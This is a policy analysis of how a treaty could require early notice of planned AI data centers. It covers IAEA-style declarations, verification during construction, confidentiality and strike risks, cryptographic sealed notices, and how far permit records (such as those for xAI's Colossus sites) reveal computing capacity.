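The questionnaire that nuclear inspectors use is a useful model, because most of its items have an equivalent in a data center. For a reactor, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, a guide from 2014, it covers the owner, operator and status as well as the design itself. A declaration could grow in four stages:

| Stage | What the state reports |
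|---|---|
| First notice | Exact coordinates and boundary; purpose; landowner, builder, operator and expected user; total power and IT power at full size; number of buildings; planned dates; status of land, power and permits |
| Before construction | Site plan; power supply and backup generators; type and capacity of cooling; outside network connections; space for monitoring equipment |
| Before the first chips arrive | Type and number of chips; capacity in H100-equivalents; layout of each hall; drawings of the building as built |
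| After opening | Chips actually installed; expansions and replacements; changes of owner or operator |

IAEA guidance allows a state to mark each item as conceptual, preliminary or fixed. These labels would suit data centers well, because a builder should not have to invent details to fill in the form. In the first notice, the location would usually be fixed, the power preliminary and the chips conceptual. The state could give a range for computing capacity, such as the 56,000 to 101,000 H100-equivalents in the example above, and narrow it when the owner signs a contract.

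A state should declare the maximum power that the site's electrical and cooling equipment could support, even if the first tenant needs less. Nuclear inspectors likewise verify a plant's maximum capacity, because a plant that can process more than its operator declares could process undeclared material. For example, 40,000 B200 chips need about 83 megawatts of IT power. If a state declared that many chips at a site equipped for 160 megawatts, nearly half of the capacity would have no declared use. Inspectors would know to ask about the difference, which may have an innocent explanation, such as spare equipment or a planned expansion.

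### Who files when several companies are involved

A data center's landowner, builder, operator and chip owner can all be different parties. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle supplies computing and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI notes that AI companies and cloud providers tend to keep such arrangements secret, so outsiders often cannot tell who will use a site.

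Baker and colleagues would require declarations from organizations that own or use large clusters. This works for operating sites but not for planned ones, which have no cluster yet. The American draft rule applied to anyone acquiring or developing a cluster, so several companies might have reported the same project, or each might have assumed another would.

Nuclear regulation offers a simpler model. Under an American rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Facility information and verification*, anyone who applies for or holds an authorization to build must fill in the IAEA's questionnaire and let inspectors verify the answers if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks in writing. The regulator knows whom to ask because it has the application.

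For data centers, the duty to notify could fall on the company that takes the first triggering step. Its government would pass the notice on to the other parties or the inspectorate. The landowner, the operator and the future user would have to supply any information the filer lacks, and the chip owner would take over reporting on the computing once it had placed an order. Two notices for one site would do little harm if both used the same site number. A missing notice would be worse, so it is better for these duties to overlap than to leave gaps.

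The state where a site is located should normally file the notice, because only that state can let inspectors in. But a company could avoid notice by building in a country outside the agreement. A treaty could therefore require the company's home state to report any site in a country that has not joined, much as the American draft covered the foreign branches of American companies. The parties would then receive a declaration but have no right to visit the site.

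### Checking the design during construction

Someone has to check whether a notice is accurate. The IAEA checks declared designs through design information verification, which begins during construction and continues throughout the life of a facility. According to the IAEA guide, inspectors on an early visit to a reactor can photograph the forms before workers pour the concrete. On later visits, they walk through the building with detailed plans to confirm that the two match and to look for features missing from the drawings.

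Inspectors also test the declared capacity of the equipment and list the items the plant cannot run without. At a data center, the list might include the main transformers and cooling pumps, and it would help inspectors confirm that a site cannot operate. This would be useful under an agreement like the MIRI draft, which would have owners switch off chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough.

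Baker and colleagues propose similar checks that a data center has no hidden rooms where an owner could run an undeclared cluster. A declared site is a good hiding place because it already has a large power supply and plenty of cooling, and chip deliveries there attract no attention. From outside, the extra heat would look like part of the declared load.

Design checks protect a loose limit on computation well but a strict one much less, because a cluster small enough to be hard to find could still reach a strict limit within months. In a 100-megawatt site, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would use about a tenth of the power and some 2,000 square meters, so inspectors with accurate plans would have a good chance of finding them. A hundred would use a thousandth of the power and the space of a shipping container. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the larger cluster could reach that draft's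 limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day and the smaller one in about four months. If the limit were 10²⁷, the larger cluster would need about three years and the smaller one more than 300.

Baker and colleagues class design information verification as a supplementary method, meaning one that is narrow in scope or that a determined state could evade even if inspectors applied it well. That seems right, because a state that expects inspectors to search its declared sites can put a secret cluster in an unrelated building. But the checks deny it the power supply and cover that a declared site provides. They also increase the number of people who might report a violation to a whistleblower program, since a hidden room needs builders and electricians.

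Construction is the best time to look for some kinds of concealment. Inspectors can see whether power cables or optical fiber lead to an undeclared building before workers fill the trenches. Until the walls and ceilings are closed, they can also follow each power line and cooling pipe to the hall it serves and compare the total with the plans. Later they would have to rely on drawings, scans or drilling, and the owner could object to all of these in a working data center.

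Verification equipment is also easiest to install before a data center is finished. The traffic-recording method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would be much easier to use if the builder brought all outside fiber through one room. Power meters on each supply line and camera mounts are also easy to include at the design stage. Some of the proposed verification methods need a secure room on site, where trusted computers analyze data from the cluster. Baker and colleagues note that this room may need a large metal enclosure to block radio signals, which would be awkward to fit into a finished building.

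The IAEA estimates that preparing a nuclear power plant for inspections can cost as little as 0.1 percent of the plant's capital cost if designers consider inspections early. For a 100-megawatt data center, which costs roughly $3 billion, the same share would be about $3 million. That might pay for cable routes, meters and a secure room, but probably not for the most thorough monitoring that Baker and colleagues describe, which could need a separate device for every AI chip.

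Inspectors could visit a typical project three times: before the foundations are laid, before the walls are closed and before the first chips start running. A fast conversion such as Colossus would leave time for only the last two visits, and the building's foundations and much of its structure would already be hidden. Prefabricated modules also arrive with their walls closed, so inspectors would have to examine them at the factory or open a sample on site. The treaty should state that the right to visit begins with construction, so that no state can refuse a visit as premature, as Iran did at Arak.

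Inspectors visiting an empty hall cannot tell what its computers will eventually run. They also cannot be sure that the owner will install AI chips, although high power density and liquid cooling are strong hints. Even a complete set of visits would reveal little about undeclared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as ready for use today but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An owner could build a hidden room after the last visit or move chips out of an approved hall, so inspectors would also need cameras and repeat visits.

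The declared capacity can also change without any construction. If the owner of the 100-megawatt site replaced its B200s with chips that did twice as much computing per megawatt, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the same halls, with the same power and cooling. An inspector who compared the building with its plans would find nothing wrong. Replacing chips on this scale should therefore require a new notice and a new visit.

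## Who may see the notice

A notice with coordinates, power supplies and building plans would help inspectors, but it would also help spies, competitors and anyone planning an attack. An agreement therefore needs rules on who may read each part. Governments may care more about these rules than about the trigger or the size threshold, because they cannot take information back once a rival has it.

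### What the IAEA may pass on

The IAEA's basic confidentiality rule is in paragraph 5 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, its model for safeguards agreements. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organization or person. As an exception, it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as safeguards work requires. This exception can let 35 governments see the information, because they sit on the Board.

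The agency should also ask for no more design information than it needs. If a state considers part of a design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises, and the state doesn't have to send it to Vienna as long as inspectors can see it again later. Under the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), the state marks confidential documents as such, and inspectors may mark the ones they have examined on its premises. The inspectors' marks presumably make it harder to substitute a different drawing later.

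The IAEA may publish only summaries, such as a list of facilities that contain nuclear material, with each one's name, location and nominal capacity. A planned plant contains no nuclear material, so it is not listed. The agency can therefore know about a plant for years before it may publish even the plant's name.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place a similar duty of confidentiality on the body that collects declarations. It would also void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped an employee from reporting an undeclared data center.

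These rules have not prevented leaks. In June 2026 the news agency AFP saw a confidential IAEA report on inspectors' lack of access in Iran, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog*. After an earlier leak, Iran's ambassador in Vienna threatened legal action and said his country had been objecting to such disclosures for more than two decades (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). These reports go to many governments, while design questionnaires have far fewer readers, so the leaks are weak evidence that questionnaires leak too. But they suggest that drafters should expect anything sent to all parties to become public eventually.

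### A list of targets

A list of planned data centers could help an enemy choose what to bomb. The risk became much more concrete on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

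After Iranian strikes on its data centers, AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Iran had claimed a further attack on Amazon's Bahrain hub in July, this time with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

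Keeping their locations secret would probably not have protected these sites. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centers it has and names only the regions where it groups them, but Iran found them anyway. Within two weeks of the first strikes, an Iranian news agency had published about 30 more locations of American technology companies in the Middle East as possible targets (Desmarais, 2026), although none had been declared under a treaty.

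Data centers can also be threatened before they are finished. In April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which was still under construction, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. TNW (2026) describes a video that opens with a blurred satellite view of the site and switches to sharp night-vision footage, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The threat was conditional on American attacks on Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026).

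Iran seems not to have known how the data centers were used. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the sites in the UAE, but highly unlikely that it knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or of where they host each client's work. A notice that named the expected user would give an attacker this information.

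Building plans are also more dangerous than coordinates. An attacker can disable a data center without hitting the server halls, because the cooling units and generators stand outside. An analyst quoted in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can be enough. Satellite images show where the chillers are, but not which ones the site cannot run without. The list of essential equipment that inspectors would want would also give an attacker that information.

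Even stating a site's purpose in the notice causes difficulty. RUSI explains that a data center that a military owns or operates is a lawful target in war, while one used only by civilians is protected. A state that declared a military purpose would be marking its own site as a lawful target, so it would have a strong incentive to be vague. A civilian label might offer some protection, but only against an attacker that believed it and cared about the law. It may be better to ask only whether the building is designed for AI chips, and not who its customers are.

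The objection is stronger for sites that are hard to see. Baker and colleagues think data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find by satellite. A list would give an attacker the locations of these sites, which it could not easily get elsewhere, and early notice would give it more time to prepare. An enemy that wanted to cause economic damage would still have reason to wait, since the costly computing hardware arrives last. One that wanted to keep a rival from gaining AI capability might prefer to strike while the building is empty. That motive is a real danger under an agreement with strict limits, although early notice also gives the other parties time to demand an explanation before anyone considers force.

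Iran says confidential notices have already helped its enemies. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the first site bombed in June 2025 was a fuel plant whose location only the IAEA knew, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reported that he also said the attackers singled out the one laboratory room Iran had developed in coordination with the agency, which he took as a sign that someone had misused confidential information.

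Eslami's evidence is weak. Foreign intelligence services had detailed information about Fordow before Iran declared it, so they could have learned about a laboratory without a declaration too. The timing of the Isfahan declaration, one day before the bombing began, also proves little, because Israel must have planned the campaign well before that. But a leak is difficult to rule out, and suspicion of one may be enough for a government to withhold notices.

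Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop sustained attacks by cheap drones. A promise not to attack declared sites would cost less. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Such a promise might not survive a major war, but India and Pakistan have continued the exchange through several crises, despite having good reason to distrust each other.

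### Espionage

Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to show compliance can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

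Daley worries that notices about data centers could reveal how quickly a state could mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. A single notice of a planned site would reveal little of this, but several years of notices, with their corrections and delays, would show how long the state takes to build and which parts of its supply chain hold it up. A rival could also store the notices and analyze them later with better AI, so a government has to consider what others might infer from them in ten years as well as now.

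Physical access is a separate problem. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how a tenant or technician in a shared data center could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. The paper focuses on commercial neighbors and short-term contractors, but an inspector could do the same. Construction is a convenient time to do it because builders will soon cover the cables and wall cavities.

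However, an unfinished data center contains very little worth stealing. Before the chips arrive, it holds no customer data and no model weights (the numbers that define a trained AI system). A spy could only prepare for later, and the owner has time to search the halls between the last inspection of the empty building and the start of operations. Inspectors would also add few people to the electricians, suppliers and contractors already on site. A foreign intelligence service might well find it easier to recruit one of these people than to use an inspector, because the host knows the inspector's name and can escort them.

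As a further safeguard, the nuclear rules require a state's consent to each inspector. If the state objects to one, the IAEA proposes another, and repeated refusals that obstruct inspections go to the IAEA's Board. A data center agreement could copy this and also let the host provide the cameras and measuring equipment, after the inspectorate had checked them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends data centers built only for AI, partly because monitoring them would not affect other computing. Inspectors would also come across fewer unrelated secrets.

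### Commercial harm

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their plans secret. A competitor that knew the size and opening date of a company's next site could estimate how much computing the company could sell and when its next model might appear. Suppliers could charge more if they knew the company had committed to a date. The risk would be greater if a foreign government passed the notice to its own AI companies. The affected company might suspect this but could rarely prove it.

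The harm from disclosure depends on how much is already public. Epoch AI publishes estimates for many large sites, and companies often announce their biggest projects. Companies guard the tenant, the chip order and the exact schedule more closely. The notice would eventually have to include some of these details, but other states do not need the chip order to know that a large site is coming. If only the inspectorate saw those details, competitors would learn little that they could not buy from a market research firm.

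Early notice could directly raise the price of land. A company often has to buy plots from several owners, and the last seller can ask for more once the project is known. This is one reason developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. If the agreement required notice once money for a project was approved, the notice might be due before the company had bought all the land.

Publicity could raise the price of land, but the increase would probably be small compared with the cost of the whole project. If it doubled the price of a one-gigawatt site from $50 million to $100 million, the increase would be less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI's estimates imply for such a site. But the company might lose the site if one owner refused to sell or a competitor bought a key plot. It would be reasonable to keep the coordinates from other parties until the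 company has secured the land, with a limit of perhaps six months so that an unfinished purchase could not delay disclosure indefinitely.

### Open and closed states

The same notice reveals more new information about some governments' plans than about others'. Suppose that two states each plan 20 large sites, and that outsiders can already find 18 of the first state's from permits and company announcements, but only eight of the second state's. If both declare everything, the second state reveals 12 new sites and learns of only two. Equal duties would be a bad deal for the second state unless it valued something else in the agreement enough to make up the difference.

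The United States resembles the first state in this example, and China is probably closer to the second. But Harack and colleagues note that states can watch one another's computing and power investments without cooperation. A closed state therefore gives up less than a comparison of public records would suggest.

A foreign government may gain more from official American notices than the number of sites implies. American records contain many projects that will never open, and the notices would help it tell which ones have funding. Still, the state with more secrets will usually want fewer notices and fewer visits, as the Soviet Union wanted fewer inspections in 1963.

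The more open state might also refuse, for a different reason. Daley points out that a state benefits from mutual warning if it has no hope of a lasting lead in AI, but does not want to give warning if it expects its lead to become permanent. The United States, whose companies have the strongest public models, would give up little secrecy about its buildings. But if its leaders believed their advantage would last, they might see early notice as helping a competitor.

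Restricting access to the notices could make the exchange between open and closed states more even. A closed state that would refuse to notify a rival's intelligence service might agree to notify an inspectorate. The open state could also offer details that its permits do not contain, such as chip orders.

### Three designs for access

In the simplest design, every party receives every notice. Each government can then compare a notice with its own satellite images and object early if something looks wrong. No state has to trust an inspectorate to report problems. But every party's military planners also receive the notice, and with dozens of parties a leak is very likely.

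If notices go only to an inspectorate, fewer people see the details, and its staff can still plan visits and influence the building's design. Other governments need a way to find out whether a suspicious building has been declared. They could submit its coordinates with supporting evidence, and the inspectorate would answer yes or no. The inspectorate would have to limit these requests, since a state could otherwise ask about every industrial plot in a rival's territory and reconstruct the list of declared sites.

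This design depends heavily on trust in the inspectorate. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, because "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture". For notices, the inspectorate could log everyone who opens a file, show each state the log for its own files, and mark every copy so investigators could trace a leak.

A sealed notice relies less on trust. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes the method for nuclear weapons sites, using North Korea as an example. In its simplest form, the state hands over a code

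c = H(m, r)

where m is the notice, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the text or find a different text that gives the same code. When the state later reveals m and r, other parties recompute c and confirm that it has not changed the notice in the meantime.

Without the random number, a rival could work out the notice's contents by trying every possible location. A country the size of China contains about 960 million squares of 100 by 100 meters, and an ordinary computer could hash all of those locations within minutes. A long enough random number creates too many possibilities to try.

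A state can arrange the codes for all its sites in a tree, with a place for each possible location. If satellite images show a building, the state opens only the branch for that location and proves whether it had declared the site. An empty branch proves that the state did not declare the building, but inspectors would still have to check whether it is a data center large enough to need a notice. The sealed message can also have layers, so the state can reveal basic facts first and details later.

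*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds several features that would suit data centers. Its scheme chains codes to follow one warhead over time, and the same method could track a site whose plans change. It combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither side has to rely on the other's standard. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. A state could use one to prove that the combined power of its sealed sites stays below an agreed limit.

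Cryptography cannot show that the contents of a notice are true. A state could seal notices for hundreds of imaginary sites so that any building found later appeared to be declared. To discourage this, the agreement could require the state to disclose how many notices it has sealed and the total power they declare, and to let inspectors open some at random. Suppose ten of 50 notices give false capacities. Inspectors who open five at random have a 69 percent chance of choosing at least one false notice. If the state picks the five, it can avoid all ten. The 2018 proposal acknowledges that a state may prefer to choose the order in which notices are opened.

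The table compares the designs for the earlier example, in which a company decides to build in month 0, starts work in month 6 and installs chips in month 18.

| Design | Warning before the first chips | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to all parties | 18 months for every party | Wide access for spies and military planners |
| Notice to an inspectorate only | 18 months for inspectors, and possibly much less for other states | A leak from the inspectorate, or suspicion of one |
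| Sealed notice, opened when construction starts | 12 months for every party | No early influence on the design |
| Sealed notice, opened only on challenge | Usually 12 months at most, and none if nobody notices the site | False entries and disputes over challenges |

Harack and colleagues think better verification is generally in states' interest because it makes possible agreements that governments would otherwise have to reject, which is a good argument for wide access. In contrast, Mohammad Marandi, a Tehran University professor quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, says Iran will not share sensitive nuclear information until it is sure of its own security. Daley sees risks in both positions. Wider access increases the fear of spying, but restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more intrusive inspections. A sealed notice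 opened only on challenge could easily start this escalation, since each challenge would imply an accusation.

A mixed design seems the most promising. The inspectorate would receive a short notice when the company commits to the site. The other parties would receive the coordinates and total power when construction starts, since satellites could see the site by then anyway. Building plans would stay with the inspectorate, or on the state's premises if especially sensitive. The coordinates should not be kept on the state's premises, because inspectors could lose access to them, as they did at Isfahan. In the example, the location would remain confidential for six months, which is long enough to complete many land purchases. For a conversion as fast as Colossus, the parties would learn of the site almost as soon as the inspectorate did.

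If the United States and China do not accept an inspectorate, they could exchange sealed notices when they decide to build and open them when construction starts. This would give up some planning time but preserve proof of what each had declared and when. Daley recommends joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. The two governments could begin with mock notices for sites that are already public, and have their analysts report how much else they could infer.

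## Building, air and water permits as early warning

A planning-stage notice adds little if a rival can already read about the data center in a county's permit files. This is often possible in the United States, because a builder needs local approval for the land, the buildings and the generators, and most of those files are public. But officials use permits to control noise, traffic and pollution, so anyone interested in computing capacity has to infer it from other details.

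### What each record reveals

The timings below are typical and vary a good deal between counties.

| Record | What it usually reveals | When it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or planning approval | Location, land area, number and size of buildings | Months before ground-breaking |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment, deadlines, jobs | Often before the company commits to the site |
| Building permit | Floor plans, cost of the work, contractor | Shortly before work starts, often for one building at a time |
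| Air permit | Number and capacity of generators or gas turbines | Before the equipment arrives, unless it is exempt |
| Water permit | Volume of water or wastewater | At any stage, sometimes after opening |

Rezoning reveals the least about computing, because a developer can describe a data center as light industry. A tax agreement can appear nearly as early, because a company has the most bargaining power before it commits. Local officials usually want a promise of investment in return. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a promised $3 billion suggests a site of about 100 megawatts. If the agreement excludes computing equipment, the same sum could mean about 250 megawatts of IT power.

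Air permits are usually the best guide to size. Epoch AI explains that data centers normally need one because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and that the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Fifty 3-megawatt generators suggest a site of about 150 megawatts, if the owner wants backup for the whole load. This method would underestimate the largest AI data centers, which increasingly have backup for much less than their whole load, perhaps because a training run can stop and resume.

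Gas turbines need an air permit too, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Federal law requires a permit before anyone starts building a major source of pollution, which for turbines usually means one that emits at least 250 tons a year of a single pollutant. At the emission rates in the Mississippi case below, about 70 megawatts of poorly controlled turbines or 700 megawatts of well-controlled ones would emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A cleaner plant may therefore get less public review, even if it powers a much larger cluster.

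### How Epoch AI gets from records to estimates

Epoch AI's database is the best public test of what such records can reveal. Epoch learns of most projects from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and permits are not among its usual sources. It finds some sites by accident, as when its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

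Once the researchers know about a project, they look for its exact address, often by searching local permit databases with AI tools. They then collect permits, company documents and satellite images. If they know which chips the site has, they calculate its power from the chips. Otherwise, they estimate it from the cooling equipment, using a model based on the specifications of several hundred products, and convert the result into H100-equivalents.

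A Google building in Omaha shows how a permit can check this model. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4.396 kilowatts of cooling, so the permit implies

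144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is unusually close. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only one other case, where its estimate was also nearly perfect. Where it could compare against some other figure, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI also tuned the model on this reference data, so these are not fully independent tests. For a typical site, it expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

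At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. This level of accuracy would be enough to show that a 100-megawatt site exceeds a 20-megawatt threshold, but not to prove that a site declared at 100 megawatts has 120. Errors can be far larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

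Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. But it also expects to miss some sites that no news report or database mentions, and many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have a lot of computing capacity.

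Epoch AI adds a planned site to the database only once construction has started, and only if it thinks the builder has a significant chance of finishing. This is sensible, given how many announced projects fail. But it means the closest thing to a public list of planned AI data centers omits sites that haven't broken ground, the stage at which advance notice would add the most.

### The Memphis turbines

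xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis is a hard test for air permits, because the company relied on gas turbines and worked very fast. Many of the details come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in federal court over a later xAI power plant. They are one side's allegations, although official records and other accounts support some of them.

According to the NAACP, an xAI subsidiary began leasing the site on 22 March 2024. By August, 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering it, and neither company had applied for an air permit. That month a Memphis coalition (2024) complained to the county health department in a letter that discussed an exemption for "nonroad" engines, which include some movable equipment.

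xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. By then the site had been operating for about five months, since Epoch AI dates its launch to August 2024. The company's plan to keep using turbines in the long term became public only when a local newspaper received the application, as Hardiman reported in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*.

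On 9 April 2025 the law center obtained aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. The NAACP puts their combined capacity at 421 megawatts. The application listed 15 turbines, which would have had a combined capacity of about 195 megawatts if each produced the 13 megawatts that the NAACP gives for the same model in Mississippi. Anyone who estimated the site's power supply from the application would have missed more than half of it.

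The application may still have been accurate. xAI sought a permit for the turbines it intended to keep and ran more than 30 others as temporary equipment under a 364-day rule, according to the Tri-State Defender. The county granted the permit on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 turbines still at the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* states that the company removed the unpermitted turbines only after it had the permit.

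The county's air pollution board voted six to one in December to uphold the permit. The subsidiary has since asked to convert it to an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12, according to the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice*. The permit was therefore a reasonable guide to the permanent power plant but a poor one to what was running in early 2025. Inspectors would need to know about both, because a cluster can train a model just as well on temporary power.

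The water records came even later. Tennessee held hearings in June 2025 on a plant that would take up to 13.5 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for reuse, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Public Hearing for SOP-24025* (2025). Colossus had already been operating for ten months, so the permit could have provided early warning only of an expansion.

### The power plant in Mississippi

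The earliest public warning of xAI's second site, Colossus 2, was a press announcement on 7 March 2025 by the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group. It did not explain how xAI would power the site. Two months later, lawyers obtained documents showing that the company was considering 40 to 90 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025).

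In July another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 25 July xAI told the state's environmental regulator that it planned to install turbines there. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines needed no permit if each stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on 1 August.

Because of this exemption, no public application described the turbines before they arrived, but the company's consultant emailed the regulator about its plans, which grew from 16 turbines in August to 18 in September and 27 in December. The last email came a week before the final nine were due. The NAACP attached this correspondence to its complaint, and it records the site's growth better than any permit does. By the NAACP's count, the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts.

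Mississippi then issued a permit for a different plant on the same land, with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. That capacity would have been a good clue to the size of Colossus 2, whose current computing capacity implies about 930 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 megawatts with cooling and other overhead. Opponents appealed the permit in April 2026, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

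The NAACP sued over the 27 turbines that month. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI had argued that it relied on the regulator's view, but the judge held that this view did not bind the court. The company had added more turbines in the meantime, according to *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a statement by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. If the ruling stands, a builder in xAI's position would have to apply for a permit before bringing in turbines, so outsiders would be warned earlier.

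### Why a search can miss a site

A search of a permit database for "xAI" could easily have missed these records, because the applicant on both the air and the water permits is its Memphis subsidiary, CTC Property LLC. A patient reader could still connect the permits to xAI. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) calls the project the Colossus Water Recycling Plant, and xAI's vice president of operations was an authorized signatory for MZX Tech.

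Non-disclosure agreements with local governments tend to hide a data center's future user for longer than they hide the building. A county can promise not to name the company behind a project, but it usually has to hold any rezoning hearing in public. The missing name is a tolerable gap for a treaty, because an inspectorate would mainly need to know that a large site is planned and where.

Missing records are a bigger problem. Epoch AI notes that local governments publish permits differently, and that some data centers have no documents online. An American researcher could call the county clerk to ask for them. A foreign government could do the same through a local lawyer, but not for hundreds of counties every month.

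Builders also change their plans after getting a permit, which allows construction but does not require it. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announced milestones with satellite images at Colossus and at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and concluded that nobody should rely on permits, official schedules and company statements alone.

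### Planning records in Europe

Each European Union member state runs its own planning system, but the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive sets common minimum rules. The public must get early information about any project that needs an assessment. The directive does not list data centers by name, but they usually fall under industrial estates or urban developments, and national governments decide which of those projects need an assessment. Power plants with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more always need one.

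Backup generators are again a useful clue, because the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for combustion plants with a total fuel input of 50 megawatts or more. At 40 percent efficiency, that is about 20 megawatts of electricity, close to a plausible treaty threshold. The United Kingdom has kept a similar rule since leaving the EU.

In England, local authorities keep public registers of planning applications, including drawings. They normally have 13 weeks to decide on a large project, or 16 weeks if it needs an environmental assessment. If construction then takes 12 to 18 months, the application gives about 15 to 22 months of warning before the first chips arrive, or more if the decision is late. European records are at least as informative as American ones, but a researcher would have to search the files of thousands of local authorities in more than 20 languages.

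### What Chinese records show

By mid-2024, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers, according to a government-affiliated institute cited in Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Analysts know roughly where to look for them because a 2021 national plan concentrates construction in named clusters, several of them in remote inland areas (Sinocities, *Mapping China's inland data centers*).

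Finding out what a particular site will contain is harder. State-owned buyers often have to publish tenders for large contracts, and these can reveal quantities and delivery dates. Private companies generally publish less. For example, the news that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it was building in Inner Mongolia came from unnamed people familiar with the plan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

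The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI by Cottier and Bye (2026). Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public disclosures to examine Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. They estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power for AI. Three of the four were operating, with chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

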